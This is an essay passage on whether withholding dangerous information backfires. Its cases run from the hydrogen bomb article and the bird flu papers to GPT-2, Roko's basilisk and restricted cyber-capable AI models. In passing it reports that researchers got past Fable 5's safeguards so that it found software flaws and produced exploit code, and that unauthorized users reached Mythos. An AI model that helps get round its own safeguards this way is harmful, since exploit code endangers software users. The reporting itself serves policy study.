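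Leaked weights also differ from leaked source code because only someone with a complete copy can use them. That person has a working system and can run it for years. Someone who had read Claude Code's source once could remember the useful ideas, so removing it later took little away from them. The number of people who end up with a complete copy therefore matters more for a model, and publicity matters less.

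### Image models of real people

Small add-on files can make an open image model produce convincing pictures of a particular person. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 such files in 2025, most of them depicting women. The files had been downloaded nearly 15 million times in total. Many were on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors.

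Two months later, the technology news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Copyright notices are little help, because the person in the pictures doesn't own the model. She has to find the copies, then rely on each host's rules or on other laws.

The models moved to Hugging Face, but there is no sign that they spread more widely as a result. The uploaders already had the files. The models in the Oxford count had averaged about 430 downloads each, but nobody has published download figures for the copies on Hugging Face.

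Judging by the raw numbers, the ban seems to have removed more models than reappeared in that one place. About 5,000 models is one-seventh of the Oxford total. But that total includes models from sites other than Civitai, and users may have put more copies elsewhere. They also presumably saved the most popular models first. If downloads were very uneven, as they usually are online, a seventh of the models could account for most of the use.

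### Whether fewer copies mean less use

These removals may have limited how many people the material reached, although people often call them futile because all of them left copies in circulation. In the three-factor identity from the discussion of demand, the number of people reached also depends on the share of seekers who find a copy. PiunikaWeb noted that the leaked Claude Code files had become harder to find after the takedown. TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 20,517 GitHub Projects Last Year* (2024) describes an earlier case in which a single takedown request undid most of the work of people who had copied some repositories to keep them safe.

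Looking for a scarce copy can also be risky. Within days of the Claude Code leak, criminals were offering fake versions that installed software to steal passwords and route other people's traffic through the victim's computer, according to the OECD's *Claude Code Source Leak Exploited to Spread Credential-Stealing Malware* (2026). The takedown may have made this easier by removing well-known copies that others had already checked, but the fakes could have attracted victims anyway, since tens of millions of people had seen the news. Either way, cautious developers now had a good reason not to look for the code, which is friction in Roberts's sense even though Anthropic hadn't planned it.

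The effect of such obstacles on use depends on who wants the material. A rival company's engineers would spend a day finding a reliable copy of Claude Code, and may already have one, while a mildly curious student would give up at the first dead link. The same is true of the image models, but their casual users are often the ones doing the harm, such as a teenager who wants fake pictures of a classmate. Removing the easy copies could prevent many such cases even if every determined user still finds one. If only a skilled and determined person could misuse a model, removing the easy copies would mostly stop people who were never going to misuse it.

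## Dangerous scientific findings: bombs, viruses and toxins

When a scientific finding could help someone build a weapon, the size of the audience matters less than who is in it. One reader in a foreign weapons laboratory could do more harm with an article about the hydrogen bomb than a million curious readers who couldn't build one. Officials who try to suppress such a finding risk giving those few capable readers useful information, such as which parts of the public literature deserve a closer look.

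### Attention hazard

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) classifies the ways true information can cause harm. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, can be dangerous, and so can a general idea that a capable person could develop without further help. He also describes an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data increases the risk, even if they are already "known".

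It may seem odd that pointing at public information could be dangerous. Bostrom's explanation is that an adversary has countless ways of doing harm to choose from and must search for the most effective one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapons programme has collected 200 published papers, that only one of them contains something useful, and that checking a paper takes a week. Working through them in random order, its scientists would need an average of

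(200 + 1) / 2 = 100.5 weeks

to find the right one. If a government publicly tries to suppress that paper, they can start with it and finish in a week. If the government objects to 20 papers, including the useful one, the search takes an average of 10.5 weeks. A censor can therefore blur the signal by objecting to more papers, but only by suppressing harmless work.

Bostrom writes that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion "often backfire" because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into exploring it. The audience in Hagenbach and Koessler's signalling game draws the same inference. Bostrom's evidence for "often" is thin. He cites *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir by Peter Wright, a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A single famous case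 is subject to selection bias, and this one involved people buying a book rather than choosing a weapon.

Unlike a Streisand effect, an attention hazard can arise when nobody has tried to suppress anything. It can also increase the danger without increasing the number of readers, if an existing reader now knows which page matters. Bostrom's example is a public debate about defending against viral attacks, from which an adversary may conclude that viruses are a promising weapon. Such a debate becomes more useful to an attacker as the defenders get better at identifying their worst weakness.

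Bostrom says that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, and that people who want to reduce the hazard can put less effort into discovering and spreading the information. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He doesn't conclude that governments should suppress more information or less.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979, the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors opposed nuclear secrecy and wanted to show that it didn't protect anyone. On 27 February, the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the Department of Energy a copy with a letter asking officials to check the article's technical accuracy.

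The officials decided that much of it was "Restricted Data", a category that includes all data on the design of atomic weapons under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. They offered to help the magazine rewrite those passages. It refused, and the government sued on 8 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) granted a temporary restraining order the next day, then a preliminary injunction that barred the magazine from publishing the restricted parts until the case was over. As far as he knew, no American court had ever stopped a publication in this way.

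Morland's side argued that the article contained only information that any diligent person could find. Warren replied that some of its concepts weren't public, and that picking out the relevant facts from those that were took expertise. He didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he worried that a medium-sized country could use it to avoid approaches that don't work and get a bomb sooner. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb at the time, 26 years after the first American explosion.

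Warren decided the case on what he called the "disparity of risk". He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would violate its freedom of speech, which a later court could restore, but wrongly ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war, which would be irreversible.

This reasoning compares publication with silence and leaves out what the public lawsuit itself revealed. Before the suit, a foreign weapons scientist reading Morland's article would have had to decide whether an amateur had got it right. Afterwards, the scientist could read in Warren's findings that the article was more accurate and detailed than anything in the public literature, and that no public source correctly described the type of design used in American weapons. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Hans Bethe said in an affidavit for the government that the processes in the manuscript "describe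 the essential design and operation" of such weapons. Day had asked the government to check the article, and the government came close to doing so publicly through its evidence in court.

The court kept the sensitive passages secret, so this confirmation wasn't immediately useful to anyone without the manuscript. It became more useful as the dispute led people to search for the same material elsewhere. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, said in a June recording by Minnesota's public radio network (MPR, 1979) that the government had conceded in court that a report on open library shelves revealed the concepts in question. If he was right, this is a clear example of an attention hazard, because any visitor could have read the report, but few had a reason to look for it before the lawsuit. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the government also classified a letter about the case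 by physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, but seven newspapers printed it anyway.

Hobbyists also joined in. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, which Knoll wrote for The Progressive that November, describes people who set out to prove that the secret was already public. Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, was one amateur who took up the subject. He wrote an 18-page letter to Senator Charles Percy, and copies went to several newspapers. About half of the letter covered how the bomb works and how scientists had developed it.

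### How parallel publication ended the case

In September, the government got a second restraining order to stop the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, from printing Hansen's letter. When the *Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin newspaper, learned of the order, it printed the letter in a special edition on Sunday, 16 September (Ultimate70s' *Sunday September 16, 1979*, 1979, a summary of that day's *New York Times*). The Justice Department gave up both cases the next day but left open the possibility of legal action over the publication (The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*). The court of appeals lifted the injunction, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue.

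The letter probably spread further because of the court order. The *Press Connection* acted as soon as it heard that a court had stopped another newspaper, and within two days the *Chicago Tribune* had printed the whole text. Hansen had sent the letter to several newspapers, so one of them might have printed some of it anyway, but a major newspaper would have been much less likely to print 18 pages by an unknown programmer if the government had ignored him.

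The letter also seems to have contained new material. Robert Gillette, who covered the story for a news service run by the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Washington Post*, wrote that the letter appeared to go far beyond any earlier public account of the principles, although it gave few engineering details. The magazine's editorial that November claimed that the attempt at suppression had led to the disclosure of far more technical information than Morland's article contained. The editors had an interest in saying so, but Gillette's assessment supports them. If the government wanted to keep the principles of the bomb out of print, it would probably have done better not to try to suppress Morland's article.

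The injunction did delay the article from the May issue of *The Progressive* to the November issue. Warren had argued that even a delay could matter, but six months is a small part of the years a country would need to build a hydrogen bomb.

### What the dispute did for the magazine

*The Progressive*'s circulation grew by about 700 subscribers, to roughly 40,000, according to its publisher, Ron Carbon (1979), though many people assumed that the case had made the magazine rich. Promotions normally brought in 3,000 or 4,000 new subscribers every six months, but the case had left no time or money to run them. A dozen or two of the extra subscriptions came from reporters who had covered the case, and the Department of Energy and the FBI also subscribed.

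Taken at face value, these figures mean the dispute left the magazine with 2,300 to 3,300 fewer subscribers than it would otherwise have had. The loss may have been smaller, because the 700 figure seems to be growth after cancellations, while the 3,000 or 4,000 figure counts only new subscribers. Carbon was also asking readers for donations at the time, so he had reason to stress the magazine's hardship. But the legal costs were substantial, eventually reaching almost $250,000, compared with about $1,000 in the six years before the case.

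Subscriptions don't measure how many people read the article, however. By March 1981, the November issue had sold out and Carbon was offering a reprint, partly because of heavy demand from schools and universities teaching the case. The lawsuit may well have increased the total number of readers, though nobody counted them. Most of the extra readers were presumably students of law, history and journalism who wanted to know about the First Amendment and couldn't have built a bomb even with the article.

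News of the dispute reached other countries. A New Zealand newspaper covered the injunction on 28 March 1979 under the headline *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, and foreign intelligence services presumably follow American nuclear policy more closely than newspapers do. Without the lawsuit, they might still have found Morland's article, but they would have had less reason to trust it.

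A letter on Western Washington University's *Does Censorship Make Us Safer?* points out that no evidence shows anyone built a bomb because of *The Progressive*. Such evidence would be hard to find. India said it had tested a thermonuclear device in 1998, and North Korea made the same claim in 2017, but neither country has disclosed what its weapons scientists read. Both also had their own research programmes and many years to solve the problem.

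### The bird flu papers

During the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists urged Warren to look for a settlement out of court. It warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, the basis of genetic engineering. Warren offered to appoint five mediators with security clearance, including weapons scientists and media representatives, to work through the disputed passages. The two sides didn't agree to this, so he issued the injunction.

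In 2011, the kind of conflict that the federation had predicted occurred. Two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded the research, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers.

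In December 2011, the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The recommendation was not legally binding, but the journals were willing to consider it if scientists with a legitimate need could still get the details. Nobody had a system for deciding who those scientists were. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that such a system couldn't be set up quickly and that it would be better to publish both papers in full after a delay.

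The advisory board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The board said the revised papers didn't seem to provide information that would immediately enable misuse, and that sharing the findings could help countries watch for dangerous strains. In April, the Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence to send his revised paper abroad. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

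The dispute made front-page news, and the two papers became some of the best-known work in virology, with more than a thousand citations each. We cannot tell from this how much attention the board's request caused. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and journalists were reporting on them before the board made its recommendation. An experiment that seemed to bring a deadly flu closer to a pandemic would have been news without any attempt to withhold it. Papers on such a subject in *Science* and *Nature* would also have been cited often, so to estimate the request's effect we would need to compare them with similar papers that nobody had tried to restrict.

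The people best able to repeat the work were other virologists, who would have read the papers anyway, so the request probably raised awareness mainly among people less able to repeat it. But a virologist with bad intentions could learn from the board's first recommendation that experts who had read the full papers thought the details were worth hiding. The board's later reversal weakened that signal but also led to the release of the details.

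No misuse of the papers has come to light, but the dispute did affect researchers. In January 2012, flu scientists announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, and the pause lasted a year. The US government also introduced new rules for reviewing research that could be misused. Without the dispute, the papers might have attracted less attention, but they might also have prompted fewer safeguards.

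### The missing toxin sequence

In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported that bacteria from a baby with botulism produced what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in more than 40 years. Their tests suggested that the available antitoxins didn't work well against it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on the discovery but, against its usual policy, didn't require the team to release the toxin's genetic sequence. The researchers had consulted several US government agencies and planned to withhold the sequence until there was a treatment.

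This attempt at suppression differed from those over the bomb and the flu viruses because the researchers themselves withheld the material, so no opponent had a copy and a reason to publish it. News reports emphasized the missing sequence, which probably brought the discovery to the attention of people who would never have read the papers. In terms of the three-factor identity, the announcement increased the number of people aware of the sequence, but the share who could find it stayed close to zero.

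The California laboratory also controlled access to the bacteria, so other scientists couldn't easily check whether the toxin was as dangerous as it seemed. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration eventually got access, and in late 2014 they published the strain's genome. Their analysis suggested that the toxin was a mixture of two known types. The following year, scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that an existing antitoxin neutralised it.

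The withheld sequence was therefore less dangerous than the original papers suggested. The researchers couldn't have known this in 2013, so the decision to withhold it wasn't necessarily wrong. But with wider access, scientists might have discovered the lower risk sooner. Until then, anyone could read in the published papers that the toxin had no good treatment, and withholding the sequence did nothing to reduce the attention hazard that this claim created.

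Nobody is known to have misused the toxin. Misusing it would have required the sequence or the bacteria, and very few people had either in the first year.

### Publishing the paper and vetting the readers

The journals had to either publish the flu papers in full or hide the details from almost everyone, because nobody had a way to share the details selectively. A paper that *Science* published in October 2025 shows how selective sharing can work. Many companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for genes that could produce toxins or other dangerous proteins. In the paper, a team led by Microsoft found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that some of this software missed. The team worked only on computers and didn't make any of the proteins.

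Before publishing, the researchers privately told the makers of the screening software what they had found and helped them improve the software. The updated version caught about 97 percent of the altered versions that were most likely to work. The paper reported the main findings, but the sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation based in Geneva. Scientists who want them must show who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. The organisation sorts the material by level of danger, sets stricter conditions for the more dangerous items, and can relax them if the risk falls.

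This resembles what the flu journals had wanted in 2012. It differs from the *Progressive* case because everyone involved had agreed to the terms before the public heard of the problem. There was no lawsuit to report, and no author felt silenced. Curious scientists could apply for the data, so they had less reason to recreate it to prove a point, as the hydrogen bomb hobbyists had done.

The arrangement doesn't remove the attention hazard. Anyone who reads the paper learns that the screening software had a weakness and that the details are valuable enough to restrict. This was less dangerous because most of the weakness had been fixed first. The H-bomb officials had no such option, since they couldn't change the physics, and the botulinum researchers were still waiting for a treatment.

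Vetting can fail in several ways. A reviewer may reject an honest researcher who lacks a well-known employer, or approve someone who lies about their plans. An approved scientist can also leak the data, and vetting then offers no more protection than the injunction did after Hansen's letter appeared. The system is so new that there is little evidence of how often these failures occur.

### Why the lack of known misuse tells us little

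The absence of known misuse in these cases is weak evidence that the attention did no harm or that the precautions worked. A state that used Morland's article would have kept quiet about it, and a failed attempt to make a virus or a toxin might never become known.

A rough calculation shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that publicity over a dangerous finding helped someone to misuse it, and that we would have heard about only one such case in ten. After hearing nothing, we should put the chance at

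(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95) ≈ 0.045.

Years of silence have lowered the estimate from 5 percent to about 4.5 percent. It would have fallen to about 0.5 percent if we would have heard about nine in ten cases. Silence is therefore more reassuring for an attack that would be easy to notice and trace than for a secret weapons programme.

The absence of reported attacks is equally poor evidence that withholding details prevented one. Very few people have the skill, equipment and desire to use such material, so misuse would be rare with or without restrictions. If the yearly chance of an attack were 1 in 10,000 and a public dispute tripled it, we would still expect no attacks over several decades. Even so, the added danger could outweigh any benefit of trying to suppress the details if a single attack would kill enough people.

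## AI models and findings held back by their developers or governments

The California botulinum researchers could withhold their toxin's sequence because they controlled the only bacteria that made the toxin. An AI company has similar control over a model hosted on its own servers. Customers send the model questions over the internet but never receive the trained parameters, or weights, needed to run a copy, so the company can choose who uses the model, block some kinds of request, or switch it off. Meta lost these options with LLaMA once the weights were on BitTorrent.

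A finding is harder to control than a model. If a company announces that its model can discover flaws in widely used software, rivals learn that this is possible and may find their own way to do it. An idea that fits in one sentence is even harder to control, because telling people what it is about may reveal it.

Announcing that a model or a finding is off limits could do harm by three routes:

- Theft: outsiders learn that a particular company has something worth stealing or sneaking into.
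- Replication: rivals learn that something can be done and put money and staff into doing it themselves.
- A clue about where to look: the announcement narrows an attacker's search, which is the attention hazard that Bostrom described. The attacker may not need the withheld model if its published results point to a weakness that ordinary tools can find.

An outsider who gets a capability after an announcement didn't necessarily get it because of the announcement. Thieves also hear about models from leaks, and rivals build their own without encouragement.

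### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The model could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it wouldn't release the trained model because it was worried about malicious uses. It published a much smaller version and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

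OpenAI's refusal to release its text generator became a large part of the story. TechCentral.ie's *AI fake text generator hobbled over fear of ‘malicious applications’* put it in the headline and listed misleading news articles and online impersonation among the possible abuses. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish the model, described a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". It also pointed out that OpenAI regularly produced impressive results, and that this announcement was special because the company held the model back. That suggests the withholding itself drew attention, though the samples of machine-written text were striking enough to have made news anyway.

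Researchers disagreed from the start about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the next day, set out a case for release because that side had received little careful thought, but didn't claim to settle the question. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that researchers have to consider how people will misuse what they release.

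OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. By the time it published a report on the experiment, it had released a model with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the full one. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary of that report, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, some of which had also chosen a staged release. OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions available by then, and MIT Technology Review reported that it had found useful applications, including code completion and grammar help.

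OpenAI published the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model in November 2019. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August. It had kept to its planned staged release anyway, to give other developers a complete example of the process.

Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that the replications had made the withholding pointless. That was true for a well-funded laboratory that could train its own copy, but a spammer who couldn't had to wait for somebody to publish one. If OpenAI had posted the weights in February, anyone could have downloaded them. The announcement made GPT-2 famous, but withholding the weights probably reduced the number of people who had the full model, at least for the first few months.

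As with the flu papers, the lack of known misuse is weak evidence, especially since OpenAI's partners found that GPT-2's output could be as credible as *New York Times* articles and was very difficult to detect. Holding the model back also made it harder for outsiders to build detectors, which OpenAI gave as one reason for publishing it.

### Roko's basilisk

LessWrong is a community blog about reasoning and AI, founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In July 2010, a user called Roko argued in a post that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't done enough to bring it about. People who had thought about the argument would be especially at risk, so reading the post was supposedly dangerous. Roko meant this as a reason never to build such an AI. People later named the idea after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

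Most commenters rejected Roko's argument. *Roko's basilisk*, an Alignment Forum wiki page maintained by the LessWrong community, gives their main objection, that an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for past actions. But Yudkowsky wrote an angry reply, partly in capitals, calling Roko an idiot. He said he was banning the post to avoid giving people nightmares or future AIs a motive for blackmail. He then deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject from LessWrong for several years.

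Outsiders concluded that Yudkowsky and his readers believed the argument. He later wrote on Reddit that he had never thought Roko was right, but had feared that some unknown variant might work. Since nobody stood to gain from reading any version, he saw no reason to leave the post up. He also said he would have kept quiet if he had known how much attention the episode would attract. His explanation is believable, but his original reply had talked about giving superintelligences a motive, so readers could reasonably take it as a sign of belief.

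The ban also stopped LessWrong users from correcting misunderstandings on their own site by explaining why they had rejected the argument. For several years the main source on the affair was RationalWiki, a site critical of the community. According to the Alignment Forum page, RationalWiki's editors had trouble following Roko's reasoning and thought he was promoting Yudkowsky's AI programme. A commenter in *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022) recalled that RationalWiki ranked so high on Google that anyone who searched for LessWrong, including every journalist writing about it, found the story. When the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk in 2014, Yudkowsky complained about RationalWiki's version. A LessWrong user replied in *Todays xkcd* that he could hardly object to people learning about the basilisk from RationalWiki after he had censored discussion of it on LessWrong.

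The idea is so short that an article explaining what the forum banned has to repeat it, so people hardly need to look for a copy. The rumour spread better than the full argument, and many people know only a garbled version.

The audience also took years to arrive, whereas crowds reached Adelman's website within weeks of the news about Streisand's lawsuit. RationalWiki's article, *Roko's basilisk*, says that people called it "the Forbidden Post" in the following months and that its present name began trending on Google only by late 2012. *Slate* covered it in 2014. Each retelling made the next one easier, and by then lifting the ban couldn't have stopped the idea from spreading.

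The ban probably led more people to hear of the basilisk. Commenters had already dismissed the argument, and later discussion was mostly about the moderation rather than Roko's reasoning. But a story about a machine that tortures its readers might have spread anyway. The wiki page compares it to creepypasta, horror stories that people share online. The page advises anyone holding a serious information hazard to be careful about visibly suppressing it, but also warns against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident.

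### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to fix flaws before other developers built comparable models.

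Anthropic described some flaws that the software's maintainers had already patched. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can compute the hash again and check that the company had those details in April.

Demand for the model was strong. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that within ten days the company was preparing to extend access to British financial institutions. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was also negotiating for access, although the administration was trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. When Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies, bringing the total to roughly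 120 organisations, the White House objected, citing security and a lack of computing power (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic replied that computing power wasn't a constraint, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

None of this evidence shows whether people wanted the model because it was restricted or because of what it could do. A bank would want a tool that finds holes in its software even if everybody else could have it. Star History's *kyegomez/OpenMythos* (2026) provides one of the few public counts, tracking a programmer's attempt to reconstruct the model's design from published research. The project had 14,100 stars on GitHub by 23 June but gained only three that week. As with claw-code, the stars show interest rather than use, and a theoretical reconstruction doesn't include the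 trained parameters.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a few people in a private chat group had gained access to the real model on the day of the announcement, helped by a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. They reportedly hadn't used it for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

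The announcement may have prompted the group to look, but they could have known about Mythos already. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that *Fortune* had revealed the model's existence earlier, after Anthropic left details in a publicly accessible database. David Lindner, a security executive, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must have broken in too, but this is a guess. The group reportedly gained access to a hosted model rather than a copy of it, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

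### How quickly others caught up

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview independently and described it as a step up from earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Within weeks, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of the institute's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute later reported that in a simulated attack on a company network, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six out of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Nobody was defending these simulated networks, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

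The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was generally available. The public could therefore use a model of similar ability, though with safeguards meant to block harmful requests. The announcement of Mythos can hardly have caused this, because developing such a model takes far longer than a few weeks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute saw these cyberattack skills as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy.

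The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* found that the best open-weight models it tested performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, although the institute warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat such a large jump. The institute treats the gap as the time defenders have to prepare.

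A company called AISLE gave small, cheap models, some of them open, code containing the flaws that Anthropic had publicly described. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the models recovered much of the analysis, but also that the company had isolated the relevant code first. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that the models also received hints and descriptions of the flaws. AISLE sells AI-assisted bug hunting, which gives it a reason to argue that nobody needs Mythos. Even so, if cheap models can do well once pointed to the right code, details of an unpatched flaw would help an attacker who has no access to Mythos. Anthropic kept those details out of its announcement by using hashes.

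By October, Anthropic had replaced the partner list with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. This system is similar to the vetting of scientists who want the restricted protein-design data.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners, while Claude Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards against misuse, went to the public. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both for everyone.

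The order gave no specific details of the security concern, according to the company's statement. The software developer Simon Willison quoted that statement in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), with the comment "Well this is nuts". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained the concern. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

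Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Many people must have heard of the weakness only because of the suspension. They couldn't test it on Fable 5, though, because the model was offline until the new filter was ready. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, people could look for a VPN to get around it, but a VPN couldn't reach Fable 5 because its developer had turned it off worldwide. The order therefore stopped all access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, even if it made the model better known.

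If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the order kept very little from attackers, who could have used those models all along. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, but it named the models it had tested, so other researchers with access to the Amazon report could check the claim. *Fable's Return and Fallout* also describes the suspension and return, but neither account gives figures for demand before and after. A jump in sign-ups on 1 July would be hard to interpret, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the order and customers may have been waiting for it.

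### OpenAI's Astra models and an unpublished report

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with limits on its cyber features, so the public version refuses advanced requests. Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Curious users can probe the limits on GPT-6 Astra, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. News about the shelved model may make people want it, but without a public version to experiment on, they would have to break into OpenAI or build something similar.

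The US government has also withheld findings about AI without announcing it. In 2025, *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had organised an exercise in which researchers tried to make AI systems misbehave, but had never published the resulting report. Such a technical report would normally interest a small number of specialists, and many more people probably heard of it through *Wired*. But developers who wanted to fix the problems it described still lacked the full findings.

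The agency's silence had kept most outsiders from knowing there was anything to ask for. Once the story was out, readers had to guess at the motive, and they might reasonably wonder what else the government had not published.

### Whether to announce that something is withheld

Bostrom's view that the best response to a hazard is often to do nothing supports handling it quietly. Yudkowsky went further in 2014, writing that experts on dangerous ideas should never discuss them, even to explain why one fails, in case somebody finds a way to repair it. Both were writing about information in general. An AI company also has a product to sell, and a model too powerful for the public is attractive to advertise. Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

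Those who favour disclosure mostly argue that defenders can't prepare for something they haven't heard of. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted both the restriction and the warning because the software industry needed time. The AI Security Institute similarly urges organisations to use the months before open models catch up.

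The two sides disagree partly about how many people need to know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers will have a comparable model in seven months and that software makers need four months to fix their worst flaws. A company can privately warn the makers of 60 percent of important software. The rest hear nothing until the attacks start and are then exposed for four months, which gives an average across all software of

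0.4 × 4 = 1.6 months.

If the company makes a public announcement, everyone can start work at once. Attackers may hurry too, but everyone will have finished in time unless the attackers are ready in less than four months. The announcement does more harm than the private warnings only if it brings the attackers' date forward from seven months to less than 2.4, since average exposure would then be more than

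4 − 2.4 = 1.6 months.

The example overstates the case for disclosure because it assumes that software makers can find their flaws without the withheld model. Many can't, which is a reason to offer them access along with the warning. But GPT-5.5 arrived so soon after Mythos Preview that its developers must already have been well into building it. If that is typical, announcements don't give attackers similar capabilities much sooner.

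A model also becomes harder to keep secret as more defenders learn about it. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the launch, and its existence had already leaked. A company that planned to say nothing would have had to explain itself after the leak, when people would have had more reason to distrust the explanation.

Disclosure also lets others challenge a developer's claims. AISLE could dispute how exceptional Mythos was because Anthropic had published examples, and the public could compare the company's account with the AI Security Institute's tests. In June, Anthropic itself faced a lack of disclosure when it received an order without detailed reasons. After the controls ended, it called for a "durable, transparent process" for government decisions about AI releases.

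A developer can be accountable without revealing everything immediately. For example, Anthropic's hashes will let outsiders check its April claims once it reveals the details. Until then, the public has to rely on the company's account of how serious the flaws are. If Anthropic never reveals the details, outsiders can't use the hashes to check those claims.
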